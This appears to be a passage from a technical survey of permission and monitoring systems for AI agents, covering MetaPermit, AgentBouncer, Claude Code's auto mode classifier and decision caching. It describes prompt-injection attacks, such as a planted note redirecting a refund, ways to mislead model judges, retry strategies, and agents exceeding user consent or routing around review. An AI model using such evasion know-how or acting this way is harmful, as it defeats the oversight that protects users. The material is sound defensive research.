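Conseca's policy model wouldn't receive the file's contents, so it would have to allow payments to any account or to none. Progent's model can read the account number after the agent opens the file. If the initial policy allowed payments to anyone, the model could restrict them to that number without approval, even if the number were the attacker's, because the change would narrow the policy. In the rerun by Yu and colleagues, three attacks on this task succeeded against Progent. NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker in this task but also refused the genuine one, because the user hadn't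 named the account and it wasn't in the transaction history. AgentGuardian's decision would depend on earlier payments. If they had gone to many different accounts, the learned pattern might accept any well-formed number.

None of the four can verify the account number from the file alone. Progent could ask the user, but only if the initial policy didn't already allow the payment. She would then have to check the number against a source the attacker couldn't change, such as an earlier bill.

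## Fixed rules combined with a language model's judgement

Some systems consult a model about individual actions as the agent works, unlike Conseca, Progent, NOMOS and AgentGuardian. In MetaPermit, a model describes every call in a fixed vocabulary, and an ordered rule list turns the description into a decision. In AgentBouncer and Claude Code's auto mode, rules decide the clear cases and a model judge decides the rest.

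### MetaPermit: a model describes, rules decide

Alice asks her agent to refund Bob, who overpaid her by $1,500. The agent reads her transactions to find his payment. Another transaction, from an attacker named Eve, includes a note written as if by Alice that tells the agent to send Eve $1,500. Both payments would use `send_money` with the same amount, and they differ only in whether the recipient is the person Alice asked to refund.

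Ma and colleagues use a model to describe that relation. For each proposed call, the model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and the results of earlier tool calls. It then chooses one value for each of five attributes.

| Attribute | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| `intent_is_action` | Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | true, false |
| `intent_clarity` | Is the user's goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
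| `intent_risk` | Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low |
| `intent_tool_alignment` | Does the tool serve the user's goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| `intent_input_alignment` | Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

A "prerequisite" tool is necessary for a later step, whereas a "supporting" one is useful but not essential. The software applies the first of these rules that matches:

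```
1  deny   the user wants no action
2  deny   the request is incomprehensible
3  deny   the tool is misaligned
4  deny   the arguments are misaligned
5  deny   the request is ambiguous and the risk is high
6  deny   the tool is only supporting and the risk is high
7  allow  the risk is low
8  allow  the request is clear and the tool is direct or prerequisite
   default: deny
```

For the payment to Eve, the model should return (true, clear, high, direct, misaligned). Rules 1 to 3 don't match, because Alice asked for an action, her goal is clear and `send_money` is the right tool. Rule 4 denies the call, and the agent receives a message that the recipient doesn't fit the request. If the agent then proposes paying Bob, the last value changes to "aligned" and rule 8 allows the payment.

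None of the rules names a tool, a recipient or a kind of task, so the same list can lead to different decisions about the same action, such as changing `~/.bashrc`, depending on the request.

The list of eight rules is also short enough to check completely. The attributes have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations of values, and the rules allow eight of these combinations. Every combination matches one of the rules, so the default applies only to malformed answers.

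A model that an attacker has fooled can't add a rule or answer "allow" directly, but has to produce one of the eight permitted combinations. In Eve's case, though, four of the five values already favour the payment, so her note only has to change the remaining one.

Ma and colleagues say that text from tool results can't affect the first two attributes, because those attributes are defined only in terms of the user's request. But in the version they tested, one model call infers all five attributes from a prompt that includes the tool results. Inferring the first two in a separate call that received only the request would give the protection they describe.

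### How well MetaPermit worked

The evaluation used four task suites from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, an extension with longer, more open-ended tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub. Ma and colleagues paired the tasks with planted instructions in 1,509 combinations and worded each attack in five ways, giving 7,545 attack cases. In each run, one open-weight model both acted as the agent and described its calls for MetaPermit.

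With Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate fell from 26.49% to 0%, and the task success rate during the attacks fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. With MiniMax-M2.7, which resisted most attacks unaided, attack success fell from 2.85% to 0.08% and task success from 62.77% to 53.92%. Ma and colleagues inspected the six cases that make up the 0.08% and found that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's written reasoning and that no harmful call was executed.

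The loss of completed tasks was very uneven across the suites:

| Suites | Task success, Qwen3-235B, without and with MetaPermit | Task success, MiniMax-M2.7, without and with MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's four, pooled | 64.7%, 71.2% | 72.0%, 69.4% |
| Shopping | 45.1%, 9.3% | 31.4%, 16.7% |
| Daily life | 61.0%, 14.8% | 54.8%, 35.6% |
| GitHub | 69.1%, 19.2% | 54.5%, 29.7% |

On AgentDojo, Qwen completed more tasks with MetaPermit than without it, probably because successful injections had diverted the unprotected agent from its tasks. But across the three open-ended suites combined, MetaPermit reduced Qwen's task success from 58.5% to 14.5% and MiniMax's from 47.2% to 27.6%.

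Those suites include third-party instructions that the agent may legitimately need to follow. MetaPermit's prompt instructs the model to label an argument "misaligned" if it appears only in a tool result and the request doesn't require it, which is hard to judge when the request is open-ended. The rules are also more likely to block something necessary during a longer task. The two rival defences in the evaluation, which restrict the agent to a plan or to approved flows of data, did even worse: one completed none of the open-ended tasks, and the other completed at most 12.2% in any suite.

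MetaPermit also depends on how well the model describes each call. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 9.01% to 1.50%, but 5.83% of the banking attacks still succeeded. The rules never changed, so in those cases the model must have described harmful calls as acceptable.

#### Comparison with a direct judge

Ma and colleagues tested whether the vocabulary helps by replacing it with a judge that answered only permit or deny. On matched samples, the agent completed more tasks with MetaPermit than with the judge: 45.66% against 41.96% on MiniMax, and 29.25% against 12.75% on Qwen. The attack success rate stayed below 1% throughout.

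Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the vocabulary, saying that the two prompts differ only in the required output. But the prompts they publish differ in other ways too. MetaPermit's prompt includes a warning that tool results may contain injected instructions and guidance on how to assess the arguments, while the judge's prompt is a few lines long. Better instructions for the judge might narrow the gap.

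#### A direct attack on the description

When an injection fails to persuade the agent, no harmful call reaches MetaPermit, so a low attack success rate may reflect the agent's resistance rather than MetaPermit's effectiveness. Ma and colleagues therefore submitted 95 harmful calls directly to the describing model. They added injected text that revealed the attributes and the allow rule and included instructions on which values to return.

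MetaPermit permitted none of the 95 calls. The injection changed the risk value to a permissive one in 16.8% of cases. It also changed the first two attributes, which it was not supposed to be able to change, in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. Of the two alignment attributes, the tool attribute would have blocked 94 of the calls and the argument attribute all 95.

Zero out of 95 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The tool attribute alone would have stopped almost every harmful call, so the sample seems to contain few cases like Eve's, in which the harmful call uses the same tool as the legitimate one. The injected text also followed one template, while a determined attacker could try many.

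#### Repeatability

Language models can give different answers to the same question. Ma and colleagues put 50 authorisation queries to MiniMax 20 times each, with identical inputs.

| Output | Identical in all 20 runs |
|---|---|
| The five attribute values | 6% of queries |
| The direct judge's verdict | 32% |
| MetaPermit's verdict | 42% |

The rules remove some of the variation, because many different descriptions lead to the same decision. Of the 47 queries whose descriptions varied, 18 still received the same verdict every time. But 58% of all queries received both verdicts from MetaPermit at least once, and its advantage over the judge was five queries out of 50, which could be chance. On average, 90% of MetaPermit's verdicts matched its most common verdict for that query, compared with 87% for the judge. The requests used the provider's default randomness setting, so a lower setting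 might make both MetaPermit and the judge more consistent.

### A judge for what the rules leave open

AgentBouncer consults its model judge only about system calls that neither its 60 fixed rules nor a stored verdict covers. In an average task without an attack, that left about eight calls out of 28,000. Joos and Pradel instruct the judge to weigh whether an access is necessary for the task against whether it is safe:

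- An unsafe access gets a deny, however necessary it is.
- A safe access that the task clearly needs gets an allow.
- In between, the less necessary an access appears, the more certain the judge must be that it is safe.

Allowing only necessary actions would make it harder for an agent to explore. An agent might write a scratch script in a temporary folder before it knows whether the idea will work, and the judge can allow this because the write is clearly safe. Appending to `~/.bashrc` is less clearly safe, so the decision depends on whether the user's request requires it.

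The judge blocked plainly harmful actions even when the attacker supplied an excuse for them. In one attack, the task description presented a planted script as a compulsory check, but the judge still blocked the script from overwriting the user's cloud credentials. Excuses may have worked better for borderline actions, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Attacks succeeded in 24 of 170 cases when the attacker could write to the task description, and in 12 of 170 when the attack was hidden in a tool or in the project's tests.

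#### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode applies the same division of labour to whole tool calls. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. A model that Anthropic calls the classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5, reviews actions in place of the user. Hooks, deny rules and ask rules still come first, as in the other modes. Claude Code then handles the remaining calls roughly as follows:

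1. Calls to read-only tools run, as do calls that a narrow allow rule covers.
2. Edits to files in the project folder run, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`, while auto mode is on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. It also concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

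The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast: it answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Both stages follow a written policy that lists what to block, which exceptions to allow and which outside services to trust. The policy also requires a narrow reading of the user's consent, so "Clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server.

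When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the run if no user is available. If the server that should review a call returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the call.

#### What the model is given to read

The three systems give their models different evidence:

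| Evidence | MetaPermit | AgentBouncer | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent's explanation of the call | no | yes | no |
| Results of earlier tool calls | yes | no | no |

Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier because they may contain injected instructions, and withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The classifier caught the most when Anthropic also withheld the user's messages, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

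Without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that proposes to cancel a job by its number looked the number up or invented it. In the refund example, the classifier would receive neither Eve's note nor the transactions that show Bob's account number. MetaPermit's model can compare the recipient with those transactions, but it also reads the note.

### How often auto mode's classifier is wrong

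Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then reported an independent stress test. The 128 requests, all for server and deployment work, had a clear purpose but left the scope or the risk open, and the agent responded with 253 actions that changed something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds two later tests, one with a dangerous command in each of 1,053 test sessions and the other with synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

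| Test | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary calls | not measured | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overstepping | 17% | not measured |
| Synthetic leaks | 5.7% | not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, all 253 actions | 81.0% | not given |
| Ambiguous requests, the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Dangerous commands in test sessions | 11% | not measured |
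| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | not given |

With 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The 17% is also partly the result of a design choice. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these cases but blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. The second stage reviews only the calls that the first has flagged, so it can release a dangerous call but can't catch one that the first stage missed.

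In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites shared history. Ji and colleagues chose requests that make this judgement difficult, so their 70.3% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. Someone also has to decide how much the user authorised in each ambiguous request, and reasonable people might label some of the actions differently.

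The rules around the classifier also caused some of the errors. In the stress test, 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows without review. When agents couldn't find the usual command for cleaning up leftover resources, they often edited the file that records those resources instead. On these cleanup tasks, auto mode let 92.9% of the dangerous actions through. The rule assumes that version control can undo any edit in the project, but that assumption fails when the edited file controls something outside the project.

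Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. The classifier now receives more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks from Apollo Research that Anthropic had never been given, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with ambiguous requests.

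Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The result gives little information about the classifier, because even without auto mode the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. A reviewer's effect is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

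### Whether to rely on a judge

The case against a model judge is that attackers can mislead it and that it can contradict itself. Inconsistency helps an attacker if the agent can try again. If a judge wrongly allows a harmful call one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A limit on consecutive denials, such as Claude Code's, therefore does more than save time. MetaPermit's fixed rules don't remove either weakness, since a wrong value for the arguments is enough to let Eve's payment through, but they make the mistake easier to trace because the record shows which value was wrong and which rule used it.

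The reply is that fixed rules can't test an action's purpose. How good that reply is depends on the cost of errors. As before, p is the share of attempts in which the request needs the action, and B and H are the costs of a wrong block and a wrong permission. If a judge blocks a share f of the needed actions and permits a share m of the harmful ones, its average cost per attempt is

p × f × B + (1 − p) × m × H

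This is lower than the cost of always denying, p × B, when

H / B < p × (1 − f) / ((1 − p) × m)

Suppose nine in ten attempts are legitimate. With Anthropic's first figures (f = 0.4%, m = 17%), the judge is the better choice as long as a harmful action is less than about 53 times as bad as an unnecessary block. With the error rates from the ambiguous requests (f = 31.9%, m = 70.3%), the limit falls to about nine times. These rates come from different mixtures of actions, so the numbers are only illustrative.

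Wrongly allowing a change to `~/.bashrc` can easily do more than 53 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, so a fixed deny rule remains the better choice there. A language model judge makes more sense for installing a library or fetching a web page, where mistakes do less harm and the right answer varies with the request.

The denial has to be a fixed rule that software applies. Anthropic's "hard denies" are categories of action, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. But the classifier can fail to recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories. A deny rule in the settings takes effect before the classifier runs, whatever the conversation contains.

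The other alternative is to ask the user, and the evidence on it conflicts. In the 1,053 test sessions, paid professional testers received the dangerous command as an ordinary permission prompt and rejected it only 13.6% of the time, or about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people who judged all 18 actions blocked a slightly larger share of the excessive ones than the model did. They had fewer questions to answer, and judging the agent's actions was the task itself rather than an interruption. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

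## How access decisions are cached and reused

In Joos and Pradel's experiments, AgentBouncer's model judge took 3.3 seconds on average to decide on one access, and an average task involves about 28,000 accesses. Calling the model for every access would take more than a day, for a task that the unprotected agent finishes in a minute. But most accesses repeat or closely resemble earlier ones, so the software can store a decision and reuse it.

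If looking up a stored decision takes time L, making a fresh one takes time C, and a share h of requests find a stored decision, the average time per request is

L + (1 − h) × C

Checking NOMOS's compiled rules takes about three microseconds, so a cache could save very little time. But with a judge that takes 3.3 seconds per decision, raising the cache hit rate from 90% to 99% cuts the average wait from about 0.33 seconds to 0.033 seconds.

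### Key, value, scope and lifetime

Suppose a model judge allows the developer's agent to run `npm test`, and the harness stores this entry:

```
key       run_shell, "npm test", /work/app
value     allow
scope     this developer's current task
lifetime  until the task ends
```

The cache key lists the request details that must match for the harness to reuse a decision, and the value is that decision. The scope limits whose requests and which tasks the entry applies to, and the lifetime limits how long the entry lasts.

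In AgentBouncer, the cache key consists of an operation, a resource and an access mode, for example opening the file `/dev/null` for writing. Programs can open a file with many settings, which AgentBouncer reduces to "read" and "write" so that trivial differences don't prevent reuse. It stores each decision with the judge's one-sentence reason, which people can consult in an audit.

Limiting a cache's scope can remove the need to include a detail in its key. AgentBouncer's judge bases its decisions partly on the user's request, but the key can omit the request because the cache serves only one task. Its decisions also depend on the current tool call and the agent's explanation of it, which change during a task. If the judge allows a file to be read because one command needs it, any later command in the same task can read that file too.

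### What a system can store

The entry for `npm test` holds a final verdict on a tool call. A system can also store something that contributes to a verdict:

| Stored item | Example | Work left for the next request |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | `npm test` may run in `/work/app` | look up the verdict |
| Intermediate access decision | a program may write to a temporary folder | check the tool call and its other accesses |
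| Input to a decision | the developer belongs to the maintainers' group | apply the rules, using the stored fact |
| Compiled policy | the rules, converted into a table for fast lookup | find the request's decision in the table |

Stored group memberships, stored verdicts and compiled policies go out of date for different reasons. If an administrator adds a rule that forbids test runs, a harness that stored only a developer's group membership will apply the new rule to her next call, but one that stored the final verdict will keep running the tests. If she leaves the maintainers' group, every decision based on the stored membership becomes unreliable. A compiled policy doesn't depend on her membership and needs replacing only when the rules change.

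### What the key leaves out

Suppose the agent makes these five calls during one task:

1. It runs `npm test` in `/work/app`.
2. It corrects the source code and runs the same command.
3. It edits one of the tests and runs the same command.
4. It runs `npm test` in `/work/other`, an unrelated project.
5. It runs `npm publish` in `/work/app`, which uploads the project as a library.

The judge allows the first call. The key determines which of the other calls run without a fresh check. In this table, a fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the contents of files, so it changes when the contents change.

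| Key | Calls checked | Calls that reuse a decision | What the first allow also permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program (`npm`) | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | any `npm` command, including publishing |
| Full command | 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | running any project's tests |
| Command and folder | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | running this project's tests after any edit |
| Command, folder and fingerprint of the tests | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | running these tests on changed source code |
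| Command, folder and fingerprint of the whole project | all | none | running the tests only while the project is unchanged |

The reuse rate falls from 80% to zero as the cache key includes more details of the request. Removing a detail never lowers the rate, because requests that shared a key still share one, and others may now share one too. For the same reason, removing a detail can widen what each stored "allow" decision permits but never narrow it.

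Ideally, the key would contain every detail that could change the decision and nothing else. If k(x) is the key of request x and D(x) is the decision that a fresh check would give, reuse is correct when

k(x) = k(y) ⟹ D(x) = D(y)

for all requests x and y within the entry's scope and lifetime. The identifier `call_01` doesn't affect the decision, so including it would prevent all reuse and add no protection. The contents of an upload do matter. Two uploads to the same web address can carry a library and a password file, so a key for uploads needs the contents or their fingerprint.

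No convenient key meets this condition for `npm test`, because the command's effect depends on every file it runs. A fingerprint of the whole project comes close but is useless when the task is to change the project. AgentBouncer largely avoids the problem by storing decisions about smaller accesses. If an edited test tries to delete a system file, the deletion has its own key, and an earlier decision to allow the test doesn't cover it.

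### AgentBouncer's lookup

AgentBouncer keeps two kinds of stored decision. An exact entry applies only to a request with the same operation, resource and access mode. An inherited allow covers everything below a folder or web address, including items that the judge has never considered. In outline, the procedure is:

```
decide(request):
    if an exact entry matches: return its decision
    if a fixed rule matches: return its decision
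    if an inherited allow covers the request: return allow
    decision, ancestor = ask the judge
    store the decision as an exact entry
    if the decision is allow and the judge named an ancestor:
        store an inherited allow for the ancestor
    return decision
```

When the judge allows a request, its reply also indicates whether everything below some ancestor (a folder or web address that contains the requested item) is equally safe. Checking this separately would mean waiting for a second reply.

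Joos and Pradel give an example with pytest, a tool that runs tests written in Python. During a test run, a program opens this file for writing:

```
/tmp/pytest-of-user/pytest-0/.../overload.py
```

The judge allows the write. It expects the tests to write more temporary files nearby, so it names `/tmp/pytest-of-user/pytest-0/` as the ancestor. The run might include these accesses:

| Access | Decided by |
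|---|---|
| Execute a program in `/bin` | fixed rule |
| Read a shared library in `/lib` | fixed rule |
| Open `overload.py` for writing | judge, which also allows writes to the folder |
| Open `overload.py` for writing again | exact entry |
| Create a second file in the folder | inherited allow |
| Delete the second file | inherited allow |

Creating and deleting files both count as writing, so the inherited allow covers them. It doesn't cover reading, which is a different access mode.

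The judge's instructions recommend inherited allows for folders whose contents are machine-generated or belong to the task, such as temporary and build folders. They advise against inherited allows for folders that also hold sensitive files, such as the top level of the user's home folder. In AgentBouncer, only network requests that just read data are eligible for inherited allows, so permission to upload to one address never extends to others.

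Exact entries also make the judge's decisions consistent within a task. Once the harness has stored the first answer, repeating the identical request returns the same answer, so retrying doesn't raise the chance of a wrong allow. The agent can still get a new answer by changing a detail in the key, such as the file name. Mistakes also persist, so a wrong denial can block a necessary access for the rest of the task.

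#### Why inherited allows come after denials

Suppose the developer adds a rule to AgentBouncer that denies reading `/work/app/.env`. While the agent is fixing the test, the judge allows it to read a source file and names `/work/app` as an ancestor. The denial still applies to `.env` because AgentBouncer checks fixed rules before inherited allows. If it checked inherited allows first, this decision would expose her passwords.

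Exact denials also take precedence. If the judge has refused to let the agent delete a particular file and later allows writing to the folder that contains it, the agent still can't delete the file. But as Joos and Pradel describe the procedure, a request to overwrite the file would be allowed, because the exact denial covers only deletion and the inherited allow covers every kind of write. Overwriting can destroy the file's contents just as deletion does. A fixed deny rule for writing to the file would block both, because AgentBouncer's file rules cover all operations with the same access mode.

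Unless somebody changes the rules during a task, the same request can't match both an exact entry and a fixed rule, so the order in which AgentBouncer checks them doesn't affect the outcome. AgentBouncer creates an exact entry only after the judge has answered, and it consults the judge only when no fixed rule matches.

#### Why the cache ends with the task

AgentBouncer discards all its stored decisions when a task ends so that they can't be misused in later tasks. Suppose the judge allows a write to `~/.bashrc` because the developer asked for a PATH change. If that decision were still stored during the next day's README edit, an injected instruction could use it to write to the file.

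Keeping the cache longer wouldn't save much, because the judge makes only 7.8 decisions in an average task without an attack. Those decisions take about 25 seconds and cost less than half a US cent in total, which is the most a longer-lived cache could save per task.

Joos and Pradel gave the agent one request per run, so each task had a clear end. In an interactive session, the developer might ask for the PATH change and then the README edit without restarting the agent. The harness would have to discard the stored decisions between the two requests or include the current request in the cache key.

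### How much the rules and the caches contribute

Tasks without an attack required an average of 28,167 decisions. Fixed rules made 96.69% of them, the two caches made 3.28%, and the judge made the remaining 0.03%.

Joos and Pradel measured the savings by replaying the log of every run with the rules and caches removed, a comparison they describe in an appendix. The first and last rows of this table give their results. The middle row is calculated from the percentages. If the rules settle 96.69% of the decisions, about 932 remain.

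| Components in use | Judge's decisions per task | Judge's total time | Judge's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 28,164 | 25.5 hours | about USD 13 |
| Judge and rules | about 932 | about 50 minutes | about USD 0.45 |
| Judge, rules and caches | 7.8 | 25 seconds | USD 0.004 |

The rules remove about 27,200 decisions and the caches remove 924, but the caches reduce the decisions that reach them by a factor of about 120, compared with about 30 for the rules. The system needs both, because with the rules alone, judging would take 50 minutes for a task that the unprotected agent finishes in 60 seconds. The experiments also stopped any tool call after four minutes, which is enough time for only about 70 answers from the judge. Without an inherited allow, a test run that wrote a hundred temporary files could exceed that limit.

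This calculation credits the rules first, but many of the accesses they settle are repetitive, such as reading the same shared libraries each time a program starts, so caches without rules might handle a large part of them. The judge would still have to decide on each new library or folder at least once, and might get some decisions wrong. A fixed rule for `/lib` avoids both the delay and the risk of an inconsistent answer.

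The replay assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way without the rules and caches, although in practice it would have hit the time limit. With the rules and caches in place, AgentBouncer adds 47 seconds and USD 0.0036 to an average task. AgentSentinel, a competing system that audits events after they occur, calls its model 63.7 times per task and makes the task take more than four times as long.

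### SELinux's access vector cache

Operating systems cached access decisions long before anyone used language models as judges. SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, checks operations such as opening a file. According to Red Hat's *SELinux Architecture*, it stores both allow and deny decisions in the access vector cache so it consults its policy rules less often.

The design comes from Flask, a research architecture. *The Flask Security Architecture* (1999) presents it in a prototype operating system, and Loscocco and Smalley's *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* describes how the US National Security Agency built Flask into Linux.

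Flask assigns security labels to programs and to the objects they use, such as files. When a program tries to change a file, the component that manages files searches the cache for an entry that matches the program's label, the file's label and the requested permissions. If it finds no valid entry, it sends a request to a security server, which applies the policy and returns a decision for the cache to store. The Flask paper describes this process in its section *Requesting and Caching Security Decisions*.

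The cache key contains labels instead of names. In the version for ordinary applications, which Eamon Walsh wrote, each entry records the requester's label, the target's label and the target's class, such as file. If all the source files in `/work/app` had the same label, one entry would cover them all, including those the agent creates later. `.env` would need a different label to receive a different decision.

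This lets SELinux reuse decisions often without the risk that comes from dropping details, because its rules test the same labels that the key contains. CentOS's *SELinux Architectural Overview* describes the policy as a matrix in which the security server looks up a pair of labels before caching the result. SELinux thus caches individual decisions from a policy that is already quick to search. AgentBouncer's judge has no such fixed list of inputs, since any sentence in the user's request might affect its answer.

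When the file manager requests a decision about reading a file, Flask's security server can return decisions for all file permissions on the same pair of labels. The cache stores the whole set, called an access vector. Like an inherited allow, an access vector can settle future requests. But the server has already applied the policy to every permission in the vector, whereas AgentBouncer's judge hasn't examined each file that an inherited allow covers.

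SELinux's cache entries can outlast a task because they depend on labels and rules, not on a user's request. A policy change empties the application version of the cache, according to the manual page *avc_cache_stats(3)* (Walsh, 2004). That version is also limited to 410 entries, and when it needs space it discards entries that programs haven't used recently. If a program later needs a discarded decision, SELinux has to check it once more.

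The Flask prototype provides only limited evidence of how well the cache performs. In *Performance Conclusions*, small tests of individual operations suggest caching can make the added delay negligible, but a broader test was inconclusive. The researchers left open how large the cache should be and how much a policy change reduces the share of requests for which the cache holds a usable decision.

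### Inferring a decision from earlier ones

A cached decision can sometimes answer a request other than the one it was made for. *The Secondary and Approximate Authorization Model and its Application to Bell-LaPadula Policies* (Crampton, Leung and Beznosov, 2006) studies this for large organisations, where a central server makes access decisions for many applications. A cache that can answer new requests keeps the applications working when the server is slow or unavailable. Failures are common at that scale. If half a million computers each work 99.9% of the time, about 500 are out of service at any moment.

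Crampton and colleagues call the reuse of stored decisions "authorization recycling". Precise recycling answers a request that differs from an earlier one only in its identifier. Approximate recycling infers the answer to a request that the server has never received. The component that makes the inference is *safe* if it allows only requests the server would allow, and *consistent* if it denies only requests the server would deny. It may return "undecided" when the stored decisions aren't enough to infer an answer.

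An inference needs a relation between the two requests. Write q ⇒ q′ when permission for q always includes permission for q′. Then

q was allowed ⟹ allow q′

q′ was denied ⟹ deny q

If a policy's write permission includes read permission, the cache can let the developer read the README once the server has allowed her to write to it. The cache can also refuse to let her write to `.env` once the server has refused to let her read it. Neither inference works in AgentBouncer, which treats reading and writing as separate permissions.

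#### A worked example with security levels

The Bell–LaPadula model is a secrecy policy that gives each person and file a security level, λ. A person s may read a file o if λ(s) ≥ λ(o), and may add to it without reading it if λ(s) ≤ λ(o). Write access allows both reading and changing the file, so it requires equal levels.

Suppose the server has allowed three requests, without revealing anyone's level:

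| Allowed request | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Ann reads the plan | λ(Ann) ≥ λ(plan) |
| Carl writes to the plan | λ(Carl) = λ(plan) |
| Carl reads the budget | λ(Carl) ≥ λ(budget) |

Putting these together gives

λ(Ann) ≥ λ(plan) = λ(Carl) ≥ λ(budget)

so Ann may read the budget, although nobody has asked the server about that request. Crampton and colleagues record such relations in a graph, in which an arrow leads from one person or file to another whose level is the same or lower. When someone asks to read a file, the program allows it if a path leads from that person to the file.

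If no path exists, the program returns "undecided", because the server might still allow the request. A path in the opposite direction doesn't justify a denial either, because it shows only that the file's level is at least as high as the person's. The two levels could be equal, in which case the person is allowed to read the file. The method is therefore safe but doesn't produce denials.

In a simulation with 100 users, 1,000 files and random requests, when the cache held 10% of the possible decisions, the program could answer over 30% more requests than a cache that reused only precise decisions. Crampton and colleagues call this result preliminary. Real users tend to repeat requests more than a random generator does, which would favour the ordinary cache and might make the gain smaller.

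The paper also points out that inference is sometimes unnecessary. If the server's replies include the security levels, the application can store those instead of past decisions and calculate an exact answer for any person and file that have appeared before.

Wei, Ripeanu and Beznosov (2009) propose in *Cooperative Secondary Authorization Recycling* that application servers share their stored authorisations. A server can then reuse a decision that another has already requested instead of calling the central server, but a wrong or outdated entry can also affect more applications.

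#### When the inference is sound

An inferred allow is sound if the relation between the requests holds without exception under the policy, the earlier decision is still correct, and everything else the policy tests is the same for both requests. Even the Bell–LaPadula example meets these conditions only for part of the model, because the full model also includes a table of individual permissions, which Crampton and colleagues leave out of their analysis. That table might forbid Ann to read the budget even though her level is high enough.

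An agent's access decision for one file can't reliably be reused for other files in the same folder. Under the developer's policy, if a matching deny always wins, the agent may read `src/dates.js` but not `.env`. A cache that applied the decision for `src/dates.js` to a folder containing both files would permit both. Before caching an allow for a whole folder, the software would have to confirm that no rule is stricter for anything inside it, which it can do when the rules use simple path patterns.

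AgentBouncer has no such test for its judge's decisions. An inherited allow is safe in Crampton and colleagues' sense only if the judge would allow every access the allow covers. The judge predicts this from the folder's path and the context of one request. The prediction was usually good enough in Joos and Pradel's tests, where wrongly reused decisions contributed to 2 of the 36 successful attacks.

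## Saved user approvals

When an agent asks the developer for permission, the harness can store her answer, much as AgentBouncer stores its judge's decisions. "Allow for this session" keeps the answer until the session ends, and "don't ask again" usually turns it into a new allow rule. Both save her from answering the same question repeatedly, but a stored approval reflects what she knew and how carefully she read the request when she gave it.

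### From one answer to a rule

Suppose the developer starts a project in Claude Code with no rules of her own, in the mode that asks her about shell commands. The agent proposes `npm test`. In the prompt that Anthropic shows for this command, she can allow the call once, allow it and stop further questions about `npm test *`, allow it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If she stops further questions, Claude Code writes this rule to a settings file in the repository, using "Bash" as its name for the shell tool:

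```
allow  Bash(npm test *)
```

The next time the agent proposes a shell command, Claude Code compares it with the saved rule.

| Later command | Runs without a question? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | yes | a space and `*` at the end also match the bare command |
| `npm test -- --coverage` | yes | `*` stands for any text |
| `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | yes | Claude Code ignores settings of certain variables known to be safe |
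| `npm test && npm publish` | no | the rule doesn't cover `npm publish` |
| `npm install` | no | the text before `*` differs |

When a user approves one command, the saved rule can also cover similar commands. If the agent joins several commands on one line, a single approval can save up to five rules, one for each command that needs approval, and each rule then applies independently. If one of the commands moves to a folder outside the project, the approval also saves permission to read that folder.

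If she still had R4, the rule that asks about every command, it would override the saved rule and Claude Code would keep asking her.

Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would permit. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write a rule themselves. This prevents a saved rule from covering commands that the prompt never named, but it doesn't show the user what the commands will do.

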